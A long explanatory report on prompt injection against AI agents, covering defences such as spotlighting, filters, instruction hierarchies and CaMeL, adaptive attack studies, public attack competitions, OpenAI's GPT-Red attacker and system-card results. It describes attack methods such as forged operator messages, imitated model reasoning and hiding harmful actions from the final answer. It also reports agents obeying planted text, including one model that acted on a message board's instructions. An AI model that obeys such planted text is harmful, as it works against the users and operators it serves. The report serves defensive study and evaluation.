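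Limiting what agents can access is difficult because that access is why people buy them. Copilot is useful because it can search an employee's mail and files, which are often sensitive. A version confined to harmless documents would be safer but much less useful. Many organisations have already accepted the risk. CISA's notice says agents are increasingly part of "mission-critical environments", where few tasks are low-risk.

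## 2024 to early 2026: the first defences and the attacks that broke them

The Five Eyes agencies told operators to limit what agents can do because nobody could promise that an agent would ignore planted instructions. Researchers had been trying for two years to build an agent that would ignore them. Their first attempts kept the agent's basic design and tried to stop the model from following planted instructions by labelling untrusted text, screening it, or training the model to give it less weight. Many of these defences did very well in their developers' tests but failed against people who set out to break them.

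### Marking, filtering and ranking

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text not to trust. In spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, the software marks untrusted text and the developer tells the model to treat it differently from the rest. Prompt sandwiching instead repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that it is the last thing in the context. Both take only a few lines of code. But they work only if the model follows the instructions, and Goodside had already got past a written warning in 2022.

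A filter is a separate model, usually a small one, that checks text before the agent acts on it. It estimates how likely the text is to contain an attack, and the software withholds any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless text than attacks. If an assistant reads 1,000 emails a week and one contains an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails will block about 20 harmless emails for each attack it stops. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then more attacks get through.

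Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's message outranks the user's and the user's outranks anything a tool returns. For harmless instructions, they split a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For hostile instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They also trained a second model to write the hostile text for web pages, rewarding it when the text confused the first model.

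The new model was up to 63% more robust than a similar model that had not seen these examples, with the largest gain in resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions. It also got better at resisting jailbreaks, which Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training, so it had learned more than how to resist the attacks it was trained on. Describing the hierarchy in the developer's message without this training worked much less well. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

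*When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that other companies now train their models in a similar way, and points out that the ranking is only as reliable as the labels. Researchers have forged the labels that show where a message came from, making text from a tool look more privileged than it was. A model trained to trust high-ranking text will give such a forgery more weight, so the software around the model has to label messages correctly.

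### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common test for comparing defences. It has four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases. In a typical case, the agent has a task such as paying a bill, and one of its files contains instructions to send money elsewhere.

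Ordinary code then checks whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might mislead it too. They report how many tasks the agent completes with no attack, how many it completes properly under attack, and how often the attack succeeds.

The standard attack was a message saying that another task had to come first. When the message correctly named both the user and the model, it succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time, with one attempt per case. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. Less capable models were often harder to attack, partly because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task even when they tried, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence.

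Adding a filter cut the rate to about 8%, but the filter raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. A "tool filter" cut the rate to 7.5%. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chose the tools it would need and lost access to the others. An agent asked to summarise some emails, for example, could read mail but not send it. The tool filter can't help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases.

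Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating the attacks in AgentDojo as a fixed test, because it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack. Many developers of defences still tested against those attacks, and reported attack success rates close to zero. AgentDojo has grown since its release to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

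### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that those results meant little. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two mainly against jailbreaks.

Three of the defences, including spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, relied on wording. Three relied on training and four were filters. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on something the attacker supposedly didn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat it, Data Sentinel treats that as evidence that the text contains instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's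 request can't have been the reason for it, so MELON attributes the call to the untrusted text.

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. All of the team's attackers did this by proposing some text, seeing how well it did, keeping the best versions and revising them. They differed in who or what did the revising:

- One method used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes would help, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with the picture of the panda. It is unreliable with text, and the team used it on only one defence.
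- In another, reinforcement learning trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes. It had 32 sessions per case, with five attempts in each.
- A search program had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attacks, with up to 800 attempts per case.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the search program on about 80 AgentDojo cases. The "old attack" is a single fixed message that comes with AgentDojo.

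| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
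| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Defences based on training did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search program raised this to 96%. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat StruQ, another model trained on examples of attacks, in every case. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and made the target model do the attacker's task about as well as it would have with no defence.

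Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, so repeating the user's request did not expose them. Others resembled office procedure, so a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of genuine office mail. Against the trained models, the attacker usually impersonated the developer.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on wording offered no improvement over an undefended model. Their figures support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attacker's success from 75% to 47%, a difference unlikely to be luck. They expect an attacker with a larger budget would overcome this too, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

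In one of the contest's challenges, MELON, a partial defence, cut the share of entries that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. At those rates, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of nine. That might discourage a casual attacker, but not one who can automate the work. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison slightly favours the people, because there could be hundreds of them and the program got a single run.

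The attackers in these tests had help that a real attacker may lack. The human attackers could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search program received the filters' confidence scores, whereas someone who hides text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it. But a real attacker can often subscribe to the same assistant as the victim, practise on it in private and use whatever works. Keeping a defence secret doesn't help much either. On Llama 3.3, the search program beat MELON in 76% of cases without any information about it, compared with 95% when given details of how it worked.

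### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

A test with one fixed message measures how often that message works, but an operator needs to know how often an attacker could find a message that works. The second figure can never be lower than the first. For an undefended GPT-5 Mini, the first was 0% and the second was 75%.

Repeated attempts account for part of the gap. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings would work is

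1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Attackers do better than this because they learn from their failures. Old attacks also become easier to block over time. The well-known ones worked on earlier models, so developers have had a chance to train new models and filters on them. A model might learn to recognise those messages without learning to resist other attacks.

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already faced this problem with adversarial images. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered pictures gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used.

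AI companies have adopted a similar approach for agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The attacker could test each attack in a simulation and read the agent's private reasoning before revising the attack. In one successful attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks.

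Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its safeguards. Because that figure is the share of individual attacks, the chance of at least one success in a given environment could be considerably higher. Anthropic calls 1% a meaningful risk. Developers took training models to resist such attacks much further in 2026.

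### CaMeL

Another approach is to assume the model will sometimes be fooled and to design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. In 2023 Willison suggested doing this with one model that plans and another that reads. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with an example from their paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

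1. **Planning.** A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it to that address.
2. **Reading.** A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes. It has no tools and can only supply the two missing values, the name and the address.
3. **Labelling.** The software that runs the program attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it. The address came from the notes, so it is only as trustworthy as the notes.
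4. **Checking.** Before the program sends anything, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels. It might allow the email if the recipient is someone the user already trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling any AI to email the user's files to a stranger. The planning model never sees the line, and the quarantined model has no way to send email. The program has no step for emailing other files, and nothing in the notes can add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains that planted text can only change the value of a variable.

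That could still be enough to steal the document, because the line might make the quarantined model return the stranger's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the document to the stranger, because it separated the two models but did not track where the address came from. In CaMeL, the policy catches the unfamiliar address at the last step.

CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. CaMeL completes its plan before the agent reads any planted text. Nasr and colleagues' attacks would therefore have failed in most of their test cases, so they did not try them on it. This design gives a stronger kind of assurance than a low attack success rate in a test because it doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker writes, although someone must still have written the right policies.

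But an agent built this way completes fewer tasks. It can't plan for a request such as "do whatever my manager asks for in her last email", because the steps depend on an email that the planner isn't allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support such tasks. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, argues that designs like CaMeL lose the flexibility that makes agents useful. This may not matter much to a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day.

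Some tasks fail even though planning is possible. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's results before seeing any, so it needs to know their format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the system needed full descriptions of these formats to complete a reasonable number of tasks, though developers have to write them only once. Small models also struggle to write the plan. In an example from *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, CaMeL with a small model made 30 model calls on an ordinary Slack task without using a tool. In another example, an undefended agent sent money to an attacker, while CaMeL protected the money but stopped with an empty answer, leaving the user's work undone.

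CaMeL also uses more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through the screen. In the paper's tests, the models generated about 35 times as much text with CaMeL as without it and processed about 64% more.

Willison worries mainly about the user. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything. He mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A defence that depends on the user noticing one wrong address among dozens of right ones will sometimes fail.

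### Taking away one of the ingredients

Most people who use agents can't redesign them, but they can choose what to connect them to. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an agent can be made to leak private data if it has access to that data, reads hostile text and can send information out, so its user should remove at least one of the three. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot. The companies usually fixed it by blocking the route the data took out, which didn't require making the model harder to fool.

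That remedy isn't available to users who create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers. Each tool may be safe on its own, although one GitHub tool supplied all three ingredients by itself, since it could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

The trifecta is about theft, but Meta's Rule of Two, which builds on it, also covers agents that could change or delete things. Meta's example is an email assistant that could break the rule in the same way as the law firm's. To prevent this, its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have a person check each message to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a job. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

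An agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. One that reads the web and sends messages, but holds no private data, could spam strangers on an attacker's behalf. Meta acknowledges this and says the rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing, a stricter principle that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would stop the attack on the law firm, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up a client's file to answer the client's question.

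In March 2026, OpenAI compared agents to employees who deal with the public. A customer service worker who can give refunds will meet customers who lie about a missing parcel or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some of the lies to succeed, so its software also limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a person in its position.

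ChatGPT has a control of this kind called Safe Url. If the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says the model's training defeats most of the attacks the company knows of, and that Safe Url is for the rest. Safe Url is fairly clearly needed, since one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email disguised as routine staff business, worked half the time in testing.

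Comparing an AI agent to a dishonest or gullible employee is useful because companies already know how to limit such an employee's access. But unlike with an employee, an attacker can rehearse a lie a thousand times on an exact copy of the agent, and a lie that fools one copy may fool the rest. Limits that suit a person may therefore be too generous for an agent. A cap of £50 per refund offers little protection if the same message works in 10,000 conversations, so the company would also need to cap the total.

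### Whether the problem can ever be solved

Two statements in December 2025 made headlines because they seemed to admit defeat. On 8 December, David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. On 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering on the web.

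David C argues that because the models only predict the next token, they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that any defence has to add one.

The problem may not be permanent. Language models have no built-in distinction between French and English either, but they learn it and rarely confuse the two. They could presumably learn to distinguish instructions from data just as well, and the instruction hierarchy was a start. But nobody is searching for sentences that make a model mistake French for English, while attackers do search for text that makes it mistake data for instructions. A learned distinction will have some exceptions, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can find them. The lack of a built-in distinction is therefore a reason to think that training alone can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how rare or difficult successful attacks might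 become.

The argument is also limited to current models. Designs such as ASIDE, which represents instructions and data differently inside the model, are meant to supply the missing distinction, though it is unclear whether they would withstand a determined attacker. Nor does the argument extend to whole systems. CaMeL can guarantee that planted text adds no steps to a plan, even though both of its models are ordinary and quite easy to fool. David C would probably agree, since he recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on them.

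OpenAI compares the problem to scams. The Decoder called this comparison misleading, and it does make the problem sound more familiar than it is, for the same reasons that a comparison with employees does. But a company can retrain every copy of its agent at once, which nobody can do with scam victims. Although OpenAI had a commercial interest in presenting the risk as normal, its admission is more credible because it concerned a weakness in a product it had only recently launched.

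"Fully solved" is a high standard. People bank online even though nobody has solved fraud, because banks can limit the losses and reverse many of them. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which programmers understood long before most websites defended against it, and which led to a decade of breaches.

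### False facts

Even if someone solved the problem and built an agent that followed instructions only from those with the right to give them, an adversary could still get it to do the wrong thing.

In one of AgentDojo's tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. If a thief changed the account number on the bill, the agent would send the thief the money by doing what the user asked. The thief would not need to put any instructions in the file.

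An agent acts on its instructions and on what it believes to be true. Separating instructions from data protects the instructions, but it can't protect the beliefs, because the agent reads a file to learn something it doesn't know. In the same way, a false signal made the Texas researchers' helicopter descend.

CaMeL would help a little here. Its labels would show that the account number came from an untrusted file, and a policy could require the user's approval. But the user may know only what the bill says about the account, and would probably approve it. The policy would work much better if it could check the number against the company's own supplier records, as with the refund that the head of department had supposedly approved.

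A policy for advice is harder to write. Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2024 that isolating the planner would not stop a hotel's listing from influencing which hotel the agent recommends. *CapLite* includes a case in which an attacker planted text in a travel review only to get a sentence into the agent's answer. The defence prevented any unauthorised action, but the text still affected the answer, as the attacker intended.

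Some evidence suggests that models process these attacks differently. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) weakened models' tendency to obey planted text by altering their internal activity while they read it. This largely stopped attacks that tried to make an agent use a tool of the attacker's choosing. It was less effective when the agent was already going to use the right tool and the attacker only wanted to change a detail, such as the recipient, and resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. Russinovich could detect the model's decision to use the attacker's value only while the model was writing that value, not while it was reading the planted text. These attacks still contained instructions, so a plain false statement might be even harder to stop.

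OpenAI makes a similar point about filters, which in such cases have to detect a lie, often without the context they need. It expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person does. This may be right about lies that conflict with something the model knows. But if only the account number on a bill is wrong, intelligence won't help the agent spot the error, and it would have to check with the supplier through a channel the thief doesn't control.

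## 2026: models trained to resist, and how often attacks still succeed

Training can't enable a model to recognize that an account number on a bill is wrong, but it can teach the model to ignore planted instructions. By 2026 the leading developers were doing this on a large scale, which required a constant supply of new attacks, some of them from public competitions with cash prizes.

### Two public competitions

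Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, hosted both of the large competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents in 44 invented settings. The agents ran on 22 models, and the attackers didn't know which one they were facing. In one setting, a shopping assistant had the customer's age, 14, and had to refuse to buy them a gun.

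An attack succeeded if the agent broke its operator's rules, for example by leaking private data, taking a forbidden action or writing malicious code. An AI judged the entries first, and experts from Britain's AI Security Institute could rule on appeals.

The entrants made about 1.8 million attacks. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model was beaten repeatedly. Entrants could talk to an agent directly or plant text in material that it read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the entrants chose where to use each method, but it suggests that developers had protected their models much better against hostile users than against planted text.

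*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later competition, which had 464 entrants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. All the attacks used planted text. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. For example, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails in an inbox where the attacker controls one marketing email. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Ordinary code checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model scored how well the answer concealed it.

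About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so the attackers had not run out of ideas by the end.

These percentages depend heavily on what the organisers counted. Entrants in the later competition could try an attack before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Zou and colleagues got 12.7% overall by dividing successes by user sessions, but dividing by attempts would give about 3.4%.

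The attackers in the later competition could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone planting text on a web page would rarely have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single planted text. But that bound holds only if nobody can attack more skilfully than the entrants, and OpenAI soon had a model that could do so.

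### Attacks that carry over between models

Zou and colleagues tested the attacks that had worked on each model against all the others. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to beat weaker ones, and models from the same company shared many weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the task, worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

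Many of the most common attacks used forged text. Some posed as new instructions from the operator, and variants of these worked on every model. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, as if it had already considered the request and approved it. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding on role confusion that how a passage sounds can influence a model more than the passage's label does.

Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. However, they published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but failed on every closed model. They selected these attacks for publication, so the number doesn't measure how often attacks that work on Qwen fail on closed models. The examples show that an attacker who practises on a free model can't count on the same attack working against a commercial one.

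More capable models were not reliably harder to attack in either competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model, was the easiest to attack in the later one. Developers who want a model to resist attacks apparently have to train it to do so.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI's earlier automated attacker had already found weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red learned by playing against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time:

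1. OpenAI sets up a scenario and specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, and a defending model works on the user's task with the attack in its context.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the user's task. Without the requirement to complete the task, the defender could win by refusing everything.
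4. Training adjusts both models. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys because a tool for finding attacks would be just as useful to an attacker.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built a copy of the arena from the later Gray Swan competition and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each made, so some of the difference may come from more attempts rather than greater skill. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because a real attacker could also automate attacks.

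OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working vending machine in its office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs set the machine's prices and ordered its stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents;
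- getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents;
- cancelling another customer's order.

The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had offered a car for a dollar but couldn't sell one. The vending machine's agent could carry out what it agreed to, so a similar trick took control of prices and orders away from its operator. The system allowed no price below fifty cents. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said in July that new safeguards were being tested.

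The vending machine is one small system, and OpenAI had permission to attack it. But OpenAI practiced on a copy before successfully attacking the live agent, and a well-prepared adversary would probably do the same.

Training on GPT-Red's attacks made OpenAI's models much better at resisting them. Forged reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

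A test with GPT-Red's attacks also favours a model that trained on them. On a separate set of attacks from Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Those figures come from Anthropic, a competitor, but they suggest that Sol's new resistance did not extend far beyond the attacks it had trained on.

### What the newest system cards report

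A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it "more resistant". Cheaper models have improved too, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

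Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far against Gray Swan's attacks. But Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. So a model that is better at ignoring planted instructions can still be easier to fool with a false story.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger improvement. OpenAI trained Astra with more of the GPT-Red method, and the share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. This time the model also resisted outside attacks better. In Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on.

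Another test examined how Astra responds to messages from other agents. OpenAI gave the model a browsing task but no internet connection. It left a simulated message board where the model could find it, but nobody asked the model to use the board. The messages encouraged agents to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access.

Both Sol and Astra found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's 52% does not estimate how often it would follow such instructions in ordinary use. Astra's result does not prove that it would never follow them. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that a model would be reliable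 in other settings.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives separate results for coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that browse the web. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which came out two months earlier. Both models could reason before acting. In the coding and computer tests, Anthropic used "probes" as safeguards. These are small detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, it used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

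| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
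| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did better in every setting, but progress has been uneven. In the computer test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.46% of the time on the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic defended a smaller decline in coding resistance as a better balance between resisting attacks and raising false alarms. Resistance in one setting also doesn't guarantee resistance in another, since attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in the coding test and 29.7% of the time in the browser test.

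### What repeated attempts add up to

The table shows why a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. In the coding test, only 0.56% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The formula's prediction is fairly close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100.

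| Attempts | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Reported | Formula with unequal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For the last column, suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in all the vulnerable scenarios, so further attempts achieve nothing. The real chances surely varied more than this, but the simplified example comes close to the reported figures.

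In Anthropic's computer test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

The 0.54% average therefore describes the risk to few operators. The risk per attempt is much higher for an operator whose agent resembles the vulnerable scenario, and may be almost zero if the agent resembles the other 13. Operators cannot easily tell which case applies to them without testing their own systems.

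The formula can also be too low when attackers learn from their failures, as they did in 2025.

### Why scores from different tests can't be lined up

Three sets of results include some of the same models. The last comes from *FrontierBreach*, a test in which the security company PromptArmor plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
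|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% | 20.0% | |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% | 33.3% | 7.6% |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as hard to attack. Astra faced a larger set that included newer attacks, and Sol's rate was also higher on that set. Astra also had its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5 without additional ones.

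Comparing both models with Sol suggests that Opus 5 is still ahead of Astra, since Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the larger one. On FrontierBreach, Astra was slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. The order of these two models is therefore uncertain, but Sol was much easier to attack in all three tests.

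The choice of safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with no safeguards, 0.5% with the safeguards Anthropic used in May and 0.08% with auto mode. A headline could correctly cite any of these figures. Companies also report different measures. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 
 gave a robustness score (higher is better) for known attacks on one part of the product, while Anthropic reported attack success rates for several settings.

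A very low attack success rate may just mean that the attacks were weak. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. Gray Swan's automated attacker found nothing that worked on Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger attacker on Opus 4.6 and other existing models. The stronger attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8. The success rate against Opus 4.8 was also near zero on Anthropic's old browser test. Professional attackers then wrote a new set of attacks, and the success rate without safeguards was 31.5%.

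### How close the problem is to being solved

Opus 5's results in the browser test led some people to think that prompt injection was nearly solved, at least for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the results with OpenAI's admission seven months earlier that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), was more excited about these results than about any of the model's other scores. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) also notes the improvement, although a reader replied that people would always find and exploit new vulnerabilities.

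There are fairly good reasons for optimism. Auto mode checks both what comes into the model and what the agent tries to do, so an attack has to get past both checks. Anthropic also points out that its testers had advantages real attackers usually lack. They could work directly on the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker may not know what system the victim uses and risks detection with each attempt.

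But zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also tested the later models with attacks that professional attackers had developed against Opus 4.7. In the coding test, Gray Swan had likewise trained its attacker on earlier models. When Anthropic published the card for Opus 5, it was still setting up a competition in which people would attack that model directly.

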